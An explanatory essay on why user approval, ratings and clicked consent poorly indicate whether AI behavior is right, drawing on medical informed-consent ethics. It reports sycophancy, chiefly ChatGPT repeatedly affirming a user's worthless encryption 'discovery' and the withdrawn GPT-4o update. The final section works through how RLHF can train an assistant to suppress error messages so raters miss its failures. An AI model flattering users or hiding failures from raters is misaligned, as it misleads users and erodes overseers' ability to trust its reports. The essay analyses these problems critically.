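# When user acceptance is a poor guide to whether AI behavior is right

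## What counts as user acceptance

User acceptance is any favorable response by a user to what an AI system does. A user may agree to the terms of a service, click a thumbs-up, prefer one answer to another, pay for another month, or still think well of the system a year later. AI developers collect many such responses and use them to compare systems, decide which version to release, and train the next one. An AI's behavior is right if the AI ought to have acted as it did, given the interests and claims of everyone affected. Rightness is much harder to observe than acceptance, so developers use acceptance as a proxy for it.

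User acceptance can be a very poor proxy for whether an AI is right. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. The conversation drifted into number theory, and the chatbot began to call his ideas "revolutionary". According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times investigation, Brooks spent 300 hours over 21 days on the exchange and came to believe that he had found a formula that could break the encryption protecting payments. He was excited enough to subscribe for $20 a month. The formula was worthless, and Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician whom the reporters consulted, was not persuaded by it or by the programs that supposedly proved it.

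Brooks was not especially gullible. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his discovery was real, and it reassured him each time. He stopped believing in it only when he described it to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that it was true near zero. He later told NPR, in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), that the experience was the most traumatic thing in his life. He has sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

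Cases this severe are rare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. But Brooks accepted ChatGPT's behavior in several ways before he rejected it, and a developer can learn different things from each.

### Five forms of acceptance

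A user consents before the assistant acts, for example by granting it access to an email account or asking for blunt criticism of a draft. Consent often takes only a click, and the user gives it without having seen the behavior. Sometimes a user appears to have consented but has simply not objected. ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, for example, was on by default, and one expert who read Brooks's transcript thought this feature might worsen such spirals.

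Approval is a favorable reaction at the time, such as a thumbs-up. Giving it takes almost no effort, which is why developers have so much of it, and it usually comes before the user has acted on the answer. Sharma and colleagues examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not their own, or with actions that went against their values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than they did the average conversation. The data cannot show how the same users would have rated a better reply, but they give no sign that users disliked the risky conversations.

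A preference rating takes more work because the user has to read and compare two or more responses. The rating is only relative, so a bad answer can still be preferred if the alternatives are worse. Users can also prefer a less useful answer. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several styles an AI might use to help people evaluate information, and the style that improved their accuracy most came third in their preferences.

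Continued use takes time and often money, and people do not usually pay for what they dislike. Brooks paid, and gave up sleep and meals as well, which showed how strongly he believed in the work but not whether it was sound. People also keep using things out of habit or because they have no alternative. An OpenAI safety researcher told the reporters on the Brooks case that the company optimizes ChatGPT for retention, so that users return regularly, and not for hours of engagement. The two aims are different, but retention is still a form of acceptance.

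Endorsement on later reflection requires the most from the user, who has to reconsider the matter and perhaps admit a mistake. Its advantage is that it comes after the consequences. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 instances in which users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and then regretted it. A recurring phrase was "it wasn't me". But reflection can also be mistaken. In about 50 other instances, users adopted false beliefs, and many acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users continued to hold the beliefs.

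Developers see some of these forms far more than others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company looks at when it tries a new model on a small number of users: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Later endorsement is not on the list and could hardly be, since users may reconsider months after the company has to decide on a release.

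### Evidence and permission

People treat user acceptance both as evidence that the AI acted rightly and as something that helps make the AI's act permissible. These two uses are easy to confuse.

Treating user acceptance as evidence that AI behavior is right resembles a practice in economics, where policy-makers infer what is good for people from what they choose. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, examines the philosopher Daniel Hausman's defense of this inference. Hausman holds that people's choices are evidence of what promotes their well-being, though well-being does not consist in getting what they prefer. The evidence is good when people have true beliefs about the alternatives, are competent judges of what is good for them, and are choosing with their own good in view. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction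 and Welfare Economics*, point out that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. Brooks, for example, chose to keep going because he thought the formula worked.

Hersch objects that even if the three assumptions hold, other measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction or figures on life expectancy, may have an equally good claim to be evidence of well-being. Hausman's account gives no reason to favor choices when the measures disagree. A developer has the same problem when users like a new model but expert testers distrust it. Knowing that the users' reaction is evidence does not tell the developer how much weight to give it against the testers' reaction.

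Permission, by contrast, changes what someone else owes the person who gives it, rather than reporting on the quality of an act. In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), Hurd compares consent to magic because people remove barriers to others' actions simply by willing it. In *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* (2018), Healey argues that valid consent cancels a duty owed to the person who gives it, so the act no longer wrongs that person in that respect. Any other duties remain, so Healey thinks it too simple to say that consent turns a wrong act into a right one. If the owner of a great painting allows a friend to destroy it, the friend does not wrong the owner, but destroying it may still be wrong.

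A user's acceptance can permit an AI's behavior without being evidence that the behavior is right. Healey imagines a patient who consents to either of two operations. The surgeon may perform either one, but the patient's consent doesn't show which is better, and the surgeon still has a duty of care to choose well. Similarly, a user might ask a chatbot to play a devoted admirer, knowing exactly what that involves. The user then has no grounds for complaint when the chatbot praises a poem, but their acceptance of the praise isn't evidence that the poem is good.

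User acceptance can also be evidence that an action did no harm without amounting to permission for it. Another of Healey's examples is a person who borrows a car while the owner is on holiday, does no damage and refills the tank. Suppose the owner finds out, thinks it over and is glad that someone kept the battery charged. That is fair evidence that the borrowing did the owner no harm, but most people would say that taking the car without asking still wronged the owner. The same applies to an AI agent that reads a user's private messages to pick a birthday present, even if the user welcomes the present.

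Both uses are also limited because acceptance comes from the user alone. In some of the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and advised the users to leave. The partners had not consented to this and could not give feedback on the replies.

### How ratings become training

Acceptance also shapes what AI systems do in the first place, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Leaving the mathematics aside, the method has three steps:

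1. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
2. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those comparisons, and can then score responses that no person has read.
3. The developer trains the AI to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Correctness matters in this process only as far as it affects what people prefer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One response is "State College", which is wrong, and the other is a statement that the system is not confident enough to answer. The user may suspect that the first is wrong and still prefer it because it is at least an answer. If enough people rate responses this way, training will reward guessing.

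Nahar and colleagues' experiment suggests that people do rate this way. Each of 599 participants judged 18 question-and-answer pairs. They were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with fabricated ones, and least satisfied when the system declined to answer. A bare refusal scored about 1.2 on a five-point scale. Participants preferred fabricated answers to refusals even though they rated them as less accurate than correct answers. The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings, so the effect on training is an inference. When participants rated each system as a whole, however, those that sometimes refused did no worse on average than the one that never did. A developer would therefore have learned something different from ratings of single answers than from overall ratings.

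Developers now supplement RLHF with training material generated from written specifications of how a model should behave, but human feedback still plays "a central role", as Sharma and colleagues put it. OpenAI says it rewards models for, among other things, correctness, safety, conformity with its own specification, and giving answers that users like.

### Choosing the worse system

User acceptance can favor the wrong system. Suppose a developer tests two systems on 100 questions each, all equally important. System A answers 70 correctly, and users accept 80 of its answers. System B answers 60 correctly, and users accept 90 of its answers. A developer who goes by acceptance will release B, even though it is wrong more often.

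The totals do not show which answers users accepted, but they limit how many wrong ones users could have accepted. If users accepted every right answer from A, they must also have accepted 10 wrong ones to reach 80. At most, they could have accepted all 30 of its wrong answers. The same reasoning gives the figures for B.

| Per 100 questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 60 |
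| Answers users accept | 80 | 90 |
| Fewest wrong answers accepted | 10 | 30 |
| Most wrong answers accepted | 30 | 40 |

So even if the totals break down in the best way for B and the worst way for A, B's users still believe at least as many errors as A's users do.

Users being bad at telling right answers from wrong ones is not enough to explain why they accept more of B's answers. Suppose users accept right answers at some rate *r* and wrong answers at a lower rate *w*, whichever system the answers come from. They then accept 70*r* + 30*w* of A's answers and 60*r* + 40*w* of B's. A is ahead by 10(*r* − *w*), which is positive even if users are only slightly better than chance, so with enough ratings A would still come first. For B to win, something other than correctness must make its answers easier to accept, such as confidence, polish or flattery. For instance, if users accept all the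 right answers from both systems, they accept a third of A's wrong answers and three quarters of B's.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something close to this in practice. They gave one model different instructions and tested how well its answers held up when a user kept pushing for a wrong one. The model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and 59.6% of the time with no special instructions. People who discussed policy questions or worked on emails with these two versions rated the more accurate one as less respectful and less satisfying. A third version, told to agree almost no matter what, was right only 8.7% of the time and got ratings no higher than the version with no special instructions, so users did not reward agreement without limit. The study doesn't match the example exactly, because the accuracy figures come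 from a standard set of test questions and the ratings from other conversations.

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. Users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update on April 25. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI has since called the release "the wrong call".

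### Four conditions

A user's acceptance is good evidence that an AI's behavior is right, at least for the user's own interests, when the user understands what the AI has done, judges it without a bias toward agreement, has not been shaped by the AI, and has not merely adjusted to poor options.

Brooks could not meet the condition of understanding, because he lacked the mathematics to see when ChatGPT was faking a result. People can have the same difficulty with ordinary medical questions. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people evaluated answers from doctors and from an AI. On average, they rated AI answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate about as highly as the doctors' answers.

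A person may enjoy an answer that agrees with them even when they can see that it is weak. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said of the Brooks transcript that "users tend to like the models telling them that they're great." The resulting habit in AI systems of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment is called sycophancy.

The condition about shaping is harder to check, because the influence may not show in the rating. By the time Brooks was planning a laboratory, he was judging ChatGPT largely by standards that came from ChatGPT. Milder influence may be common. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that emotional support from an AI shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose to receive it. If preferences shift toward the AI, its ratings could rise over time without the system improving.

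Users may accept a chatbot because their other options are poor. Sharma and colleagues found that about a quarter of the users who leaned on Claude most heavily had no working support from other people (it was absent, estranged or rejected). Someone in that position may sincerely rate a chatbot highly, but the rating may show only that the chatbot is better than having nobody to talk to, which is a low standard for emotional support.

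These conditions also affect permission, but not equally. A user who does not understand a request, or whom the system has manipulated into agreeing, has not given valid consent. There is more dispute about whether consent counts when every alternative is bad. Liking to be agreed with need not undermine consent. People who know they like flattery can ask for it, and the system does not wrong them by providing it, but their approval is very weak evidence that what it told them was true.

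## Informed consent in medicine and online

A patient permits an operation by signing a consent form, and a chatbot's user accepts its terms by clicking "I agree". Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about when a patient's signature amounts to real permission, and researchers have measured how often patients understand what they sign. Much of what they found also applies to agreeing online.

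### What valid consent requires

After the Second World War, the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg wrote a code for medical experiments that made the subject's voluntary consent essential. In the Belmont Report of 1979, a US national commission set out what this consent requires. The commission said researchers must give subjects enough information, including the procedure, its purpose, its risks and expected benefits, and any alternative treatments. They must also make sure subjects understand it, and this duty grows with the risk. The commission suggested an oral or written test in some cases. The agreement must also be voluntary, which rules out coercion (threatening harm to get agreement) and undue influence (such as offering an excessive reward).

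A person also needs the capacity to understand and decide. The commission discusses capacity under comprehension, while the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress list it separately, as competence. Their list, which the encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements* reproduces, has seven elements: competence, voluntariness, disclosure, a recommendation, understanding, a decision and authorization. A decision differs from authorization because a patient can decide that surgery is the best plan without yet telling the surgeon to go ahead.

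People disagree about how much a doctor has to disclose. Eyal (2025) describes three legal standards in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Informed Consent*. The doctor may have to disclose what doctors customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient, whose values may be unusual, would want to know. Courts in the United States, England and Wales have largely moved away from professional custom, reasoning that patients should decide which facts matter to them. For research, the Belmont commission thought even the reasonable-patient standard was too weak. Volunteers take risks they have no medical need to take, so they may want to know more than patients do.

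It is hardest to judge whether consent is voluntary when a person has no decent alternative. Eyal considers a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some ethicists think his consent is involuntary. But a rich woman who must choose between death and a drug with nasty side effects has no decent alternative either, and nobody concludes that her doctor must withhold the drug. One response is that consent is involuntary only if the offer itself unfairly takes options away, as a mugger's demand does and the trial does not. Still, if the investigators gave the man the drug whether or not he joined, his decision to join would seem more voluntary. Someone who confides in a chatbot because they can't afford a therapist is in a similar position. They can probably give valid consent, but it would count for more if they could have chosen a therapist instead.

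### Authorization and paperwork

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two senses of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person who understands a proposal and is not controlled by others intentionally authorizes someone to carry it out. The second is effective consent, which is whatever satisfies the rules of an institution such as a hospital or court.

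Effective consent and autonomous authorization can each occur without the other. A patient who signs a form without reading it has given effective consent but has not autonomously authorized much. A well-informed sixteen-year-old may autonomously authorize a treatment and still need a parent's signature before the hospital will go ahead.

Institutions rely on effective consent because it is easy to check. An administrator can see whether a form is signed, but would have to question the patient to find out what they understood. The signature is therefore a proxy for autonomous authorization, much as a thumbs-up is a proxy for a good answer. Researchers have tested how good a proxy it is by questioning people who have signed.

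### What trial participants understand

In 1982 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues reported on interviews with psychiatric patients taking part in research. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007) recount in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* that many of the patients did not appreciate the difference between research and treatment. A doctor treating a patient picks the drug that seems best for that person, whereas a randomized trial assigns drugs by chance and may give some participants a placebo, which has no active ingredient. Appelbaum's team called the patients' mistake the therapeutic misconception.

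Charles Lidz, Appelbaum and others later measured how common the therapeutic misconception was. *Method for a Study of Therapeutic Misconception* (Grisso, 2002) describes their procedure. They interviewed 225 people who had just volunteered for one of 44 clinical studies at two academic medical centers, usually on the day they consented. Each interview took 30 to 45 minutes, and the researchers looked for two errors. Some people believed the study would adjust their treatment to their own needs when its design did not allow that. Others expected a benefit that was medically impossible or inconsistent with the design.

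*Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* (2006) reports that 31% of participants made the error about individual treatment, 51% made the error about benefit, and 62% made at least one of them. Forgetting cannot explain much of this, since the interviews came so soon after consent. A lack of schooling cannot fully explain it either, because participants averaged 14 years of education, although those with less education were more likely to make the errors.

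Other researchers suspect that such figures are too high. *Could the High Prevalence of Therapeutic Misconception Partly Be a Measurement Problem?* describes an experiment that tested whether people who are asked about the purpose of research answer with their own reasons for joining. Someone who replies "to get better" may still know why the scientists are running the trial. *Therapeutic misconception not well understood* (2013) reports on a study in which most participants wanted a therapeutic benefit, especially those with no other treatment left, but understood randomization. Henderson and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by defining the misconception as not understanding that the purpose of research is to produce general knowledge, whether or not participants might also benefit. Under this definition, people can hope to benefit without having the misconception.

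The misconception is different from a simple error about the odds. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* discusses "therapeutic misestimation", in which participants know that they are in a study but overestimate the likely benefit or underestimate the risk. How much this matters depends on the person. Badly underestimating the chance of nerve damage in the fingertips is a much more serious mistake for a professional violinist than for most people.

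AI users can make both kinds of error. They might think a chatbot has a therapist's duties toward them, which is a mistake about what kind of thing it is. Or they might understand what it is but overestimate its accuracy, believing it is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 70%. That can still be serious if the question is about a drug dose.

The broadest figures on comprehension come from *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015), which pooled 103 studies.

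| Aspect of the trial | Participants who understood it |
|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomization | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% of participants could name even one risk, and understanding had not improved in 30 years. Some may have forgotten what they were told, because a few studies questioned people years after they consented. The pooled figures also put the therapeutic misconception at about 38%, well below the 62% that Lidz and his colleagues found, but the pooled studies used a different test, whether people realized that success was uncertain. The exact rate is therefore hard to interpret without the definition, but even at the lower rate, more than a third of participants misunderstood something basic.

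Participants are also poor judges of their own understanding. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested people's knowledge with questionnaires. In one of these, on rheumatology patients in Argentina, 51.4% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% showed that level when tested. Most of the patients remembered reading the whole consent form. A developer would probably learn little from users saying they understood the terms.

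Better explanations do help. In *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (2017), Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues explained the scientific reasons for a trial's design to some participants, chosen at random. These participants scored 24.9 on a measure of the misconception, compared with 30.9 for the comparison group, and were not significantly less willing to join a trial. The trials were hypothetical, so people facing a real one might react differently, but the result gives some reason to doubt that frank explanations would drive volunteers away.

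### How much understanding is enough?

In *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2021) cite a study of US patients in cancer trials. Of these patients, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had already proved to be the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. If valid consent requires people to understand everything they are told, a great deal of medical research has gone ahead without it, and the researchers gravely wronged these patients. One would then expect an outcry, but Millum and Bromwich point out that hardly anyone reacts as if this were so.

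Even experts waver on what people must understand to give informed consent. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel that agreed on a set of facts people must understand before they donate samples to a biobank, a store of tissue for future research. The panel then saw data showing that a third of potential donors failed to understand all of these facts, even after reviewing the material and retaking the test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were now unwilling to turn away donors who had not understood.

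Millum and Bromwich conclude that the requirement was wrong, not that the experts were lax. Their main argument compares two cases. In both, a researcher is recruiting for a trial of a drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D. She tells a volunteer about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks, and he understands and agrees. In the first case, she knows only about A and B, through no fault of her own. In the second, she also knows about C and hides it. His consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, even though he understands the same facts in both, so her conduct must make the difference.

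One view is that disclosure mainly serves to prevent a kind of illegitimate control. The researcher must share whatever she knows, has reason to think relevant, and could reasonably be expected to mention. The volunteer needs to understand much less: that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. His consent may therefore be valid even if every risk was properly explained and he missed some of the explanation. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends the three requirements for understanding at greater length.

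Whether participants count as understanding what they consent to then depends largely on how one describes it. Nearly all of them understand that they will take a certain pill every day for six months, but those with the therapeutic misconception may not understand that they are taking part in an experiment.

The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill also reject the demand for full comprehension in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). They treat consent as a waiver. People have claims against others, such as not to be cut, drugged or deceived, and by consenting they set aside particular claims for a particular purpose. A patient who agrees to an injection waives the claim not to be pricked with that needle but keeps all the others, including the claim not to be lied to about what is in the syringe. The patient needs to know which claims are at stake, but does not need to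 understand the pharmacology in detail. On this account, as Eyal explains, consent protects people from abuses such as deceit and coercion. Manson and O'Neill think it may be enough for patients to have ready access to the information in case they suspect such an abuse.

Eyal objects that this leaves something out. If a doctor gives an excellent explanation but then discovers that the patient has misunderstood a crucial risk, the doctor ought to try again. Preventing abuse cannot be the reason, because nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent*, a commentary on Millum and Bromwich, similarly calls it puzzling that they omit respect for autonomy from the functions of consent, since the basic meaning of informed consent is autonomous authorization. Millum and Bromwich can reply that they are only asking when consent is valid, and that doctors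 have other duties, which may well include explaining the risk again.

Consent can probably be valid without full comprehension, since otherwise almost nobody could consent to anything complicated. Such consent gives permission, but the less a person has to understand to give it, the less anyone can infer from it about the merits of what they agreed to.

### Why consent is not enough in research

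In research ethics, even perfect consent is not enough to make a study acceptable. *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, 2000) draws on the main ethical codes to set out seven requirements. A study must have social or scientific value, use valid methods, select its subjects fairly, offer a favorable balance of risks and benefits, pass independent review, obtain informed consent, and treat the people who enroll with respect. Consent comes sixth because the list follows the order in which researchers plan and run a study, so they should have dealt with the first five before they ask anyone to sign.

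The requirement of valid methods shows why consent alone does not make a study ethical. Suppose a trial has too few subjects to give a reliable answer. The volunteers may understand this and be happy to take part, but the researchers are still exposing them to risk for nothing. Emanuel and colleagues consider such a trial unethical even if someone might later combine its results with those of other small trials. Independent review is necessary because researchers have careers and funding at stake. People with no connection to the study should judge whether its risks are acceptable.

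Fair selection of research subjects protects people whose agreement is too easy to get. The Belmont Report warns against choosing subjects because they are readily available, in a compromised position or easy to manipulate. Its main American example is the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed the course of untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and kept effective treatment from them long after it had become generally available. Better consent forms would have exposed the deception, but placing the burden on those men would still have been unfair.

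According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, most theorists assume that consent alone is not enough to justify exposing some people to risk for the benefit of others. Consent is also not always necessary. In an emergency, doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would have agreed.

A developer that tests a new model on some of its users faces several of the same questions as a medical researcher, though it is not usually doing medical research. Users may agree to a test from which nobody learns anything, that carries unreasonable risks, or that puts more than a fair share of the risks on lonely or unwell users. Independent review seems especially relevant. When OpenAI tested its flattering update to GPT-4o, the company that wanted to release the model also decided how much weight to give the testers who had doubts about it.

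### Clicking "I agree"

People who sign up for an online service seldom read what they are agreeing to. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch showed this in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018). They invited 543 university students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. At an ordinary reading speed, its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read and its terms of service about 16 minutes. Three quarters of the students skipped the privacy policy by using a "quick join" button, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. All of the students saw the terms of service. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% accepted. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the National Security Agency and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, but 98% of the students missed these clauses.

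In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, the students gave something like effective consent without autonomous authorization, though no court would enforce the clause about the child. Online sign-up also lacks most of a clinic's safeguards. Usually nobody checks whether the user has understood, and nobody is there to notice if the user is a child or having a manic episode.

This kind of consent fails even a lower standard of understanding. The students knew that they were agreeing to something and how to refuse. But most had little idea what they were agreeing to, which is one of the three things that even Millum and Bromwich say a person must understand. It is also doubtful whether NameDrop disclosed the clauses in the relevant sense. Eyal counts it as a form of deceit when a doctor explains a treatment in obscure Latin terms, foreseeing that the patient won't follow, even if the doctor only means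 to impress. A company does something similar when it puts an alarming clause into a document it knows almost nobody reads.

A more complete document would not help, because a list of every serious risk can be too long for anyone to take in. Eyal notes that medical consent forms already have this problem. He suggests that if it still seems wrong to leave major risks off the form, disclosure may have some purpose besides comprehension, such as transparency and accountability. Terms of service can serve this purpose even if users ignore them, because a journalist or regulator can read them and object. But then the protection comes from the journalist or regulator, and the user's click adds very little to it.

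### Agreeing to an open-ended system

Even a user who read every word of the terms would not know what a chatbot was going to do. A patient who consents to gallbladder removal can form a fair idea of the operation, and surgeons have figures on how often it goes wrong. A chatbot's behavior depends on what the user types, what came earlier in the conversation, and updates the developer has not yet made. Allan Brooks could not have foreseen from his first question, about pi, the delusion that followed. Anyone who signed up for ChatGPT in March 2025 agreed to use it before OpenAI released the April update that made it flatter users.

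A user could still understand some useful things in advance. The system can state falsehoods fluently. Its developer trained it partly on what people like to hear, and it may agree with a user who is wrong. A long conversation may go somewhere that neither the user nor the developer expected. Knowing these general facts guards against the equivalent of the therapeutic misconception, even if it doesn't let the user predict particular responses.

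Risks that nobody knows about need not invalidate consent, as Millum and Bromwich's example of a drug trial shows. Their argument gives a developer much less excuse for failing to disclose risks it knows about. Anthropic, for example, has published figures on how often Claude could seriously distort a user's view of reality, but few users are likely to see the research paper. If a developer has reason to think that such figures would matter to people who are about to rely on its chatbot for emotional support, it should put them where those people will see them. The researcher in the drug trial example is excused only because her ignorance is not negligent, so a developer could not escape this duty by choosing not to look for problems.

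Philosophers have considered a harder case, in which an experience changes a person's values or preferences so much that no amount of information would let them grasp beforehand what it will be like. Eyal reports one proposal that consent to such an experience remains valid as long as people know that their understanding is poor and choose to go ahead anyway. This could cover a user who starts a relationship with a companion chatbot knowing that they can't predict how it will affect them. But the proposal requires people to recognize how little they understand, and the evidence from the Argentine patients suggests that many do not. A further problem is whether people can judge an influence soundly after it has changed them.

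Knowing about an influence may also fail to protect people from it. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue this about social robots, which use smiles, eye contact and other human signals to get people to respond. They describe one robot that got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by following a script suited to their cultural background. Another got people to share intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. People may be unable to resist bonding with such a machine, just as viewers grow attached to television characters they know are fictional. Berzuk and colleagues therefore doubt that informing users is always enough for them to make a meaningful decision.

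They also say that people respond more strongly to a robot in the room than to a character on a screen, so these findings apply only partly to chatbots. But one of their examples is Replika, an AI companion chatbot. In 2023 the company behind it removed its ability to hold erotic conversations. Users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for people whose "relationships" had begun before the change. These users had agreed to a product that the company could change at any time. They were formally free to leave, but by then leaving would have meant losing the companion.

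Agreeing to use a chatbot is in some ways like telling a doctor to do whatever the doctor thinks best. Bioethicists usually discourage such blanket consent and encourage patients to decide as treatment goes along. They allow some exceptions. Since 2018, for example, US regulations have let people who give blood for one study authorize its use in future research without being asked each time. Eyal finds general permission fairly easy to accept if the person can withdraw it at any time. A chatbot user can also stop at any time, but first has to notice that something is wrong, which Brooks was slow to do.

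Asking users for a new signature before every chatbot reply would be absurd, and medicine has no equivalent requirement. A nurse with a long line of patients need not explain the remote risks of a blood draw to each of them, and few people would want a warning before a chatbot corrects their spelling. According to Eyal, consent needs to be more robust when an intervention is riskier, has a larger effect on someone's life, is more private or raises controversial questions of value, and when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and little supervision. A chatbot that advises someone on whether to leave their husband meets most of these conditions, especially if its developer profits from continued use. The developer could reasonably ask for specific permission before the system takes on such a role or acts on a user's accounts.

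Some duties continue after a person consents. Emanuel and colleagues say researchers must monitor participants' welfare, tell them about newly discovered risks and let them withdraw. A developer could likewise tell existing users when it finds that a model has been flattering them, and ask for consent again when an update changes how the system behaves toward them.

It should also be easier to withdraw consent than to give it. If a competent patient refuses a safe and beneficial operation because of a simple misunderstanding, and there is no time to clear it up, doctors still may not restrain the patient and operate. A lack of information can invalidate consent without invalidating a refusal. So a user who turns off a chatbot's memory because they misunderstand what it stores is entitled to have it stay off, even though the same misunderstanding might have invalidated their consent to turning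 it on.

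## Approval of answers that users cannot check

Users can judge only the parts of an AI's answer that they can see and understand. If a developer trains a model on their approval, the training rewards answers that look right in those parts. A mistake that users cannot detect does not lower the rating, and hiding a mistake may even raise it, because an answer with no visible problems looks better than one with acknowledged mistakes.

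### Three obstacles to checking

People may fail to notice a mistake because they lack expertise, because they lack time, or because the relevant facts are hidden from them.

Lack of expertise is probably the most familiar obstacle to checking an answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations between people and AI models. Of the 12 responses that contained factual claims, 9 had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors, and two users picked the option with the most mistakes. By contrast, a user who was an expert in Italian comics kept challenging the model until it made something up. Expertise matters for tone as well as facts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts identified some replies to people with troubles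 as dismissive. In 48% of these conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the same reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding.

Someone with the right expertise may still have only a few minutes to judge a long document or a complicated program. More time would help this person much more than it would help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

More time or expertise does not help users check an answer when the relevant facts are hidden from them. When ChatGPT searches the web, the user sees its answer but may not see the pages it read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that users rate such answers anyway, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on the ratings. An AI agent that runs commands on a computer does even more of its work out of the user's sight, and even a professional programmer with plenty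 of time cannot find an error message that never reached the log.

### How a hidden failure gets the better rating

Lang and colleagues use the example of an assistant that has to install two pieces of software. The first installation works and the second fails. The rater sees only the log, and the assistant can either leave the error message there or run the command in a way that suppresses error messages.

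Suppose the rater would give a score of 0 if the assistant never tried to install the second program, −4 if it tried and failed, and −6 if it failed and hid the failure, since nobody would know there was a problem to fix. (These scores are made up.) When the second program doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried. The rater's expected score is therefore 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2.

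| What the assistant does | What the log shows | True score | Score the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the failure | An error message | −4 | −4 |
| Hides the failure | Nothing | −6 | −1.2 |

The rater prefers the log from the assistant that hid the failure, although that assistant did worse. RLHF theory commonly assumes that a rater chooses one response over another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the first response's expected score minus the second's, in units that keep the formula simple. Under this assumption, the rater picks the log that hides the failure 94% of the time, while someone who could see everything would pick it only 12% of the time.

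A rater can make this mistake even if they think the assistant has probably hidden a failure. If they give a hidden failure probability *p*, they expect a score of −6*p* from the silent log, which is better than −4 whenever *p* is below two thirds. Successful installations look the same whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, so suppressing them never lowers its rating. Training will therefore teach the assistant to suppress errors every time.

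### Inflated performance and overjustification

Lang and colleagues prove that in such cases, RLHF with unlimited comparisons produces the behavior with the highest average apparent value, which is the value a rater expects given what they can see. That may not be the behavior with the highest true value. The difference between the two values is an overestimation error when the apparent value is higher and an underestimation error when it is lower. In the example, the overestimation error for the assistant that hides its failure is 4.8.

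They define two ways this can go wrong, each relative to the behavior that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the AI's apparent value is higher, and raters overestimate it more on average.
- **Overjustification:** the AI's true value is lower, and raters underestimate it less on average.

The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Under this assumption, if the behavior RLHF favors is not truly best, and the truly best behavior is not one that RLHF favors, the favored behavior must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

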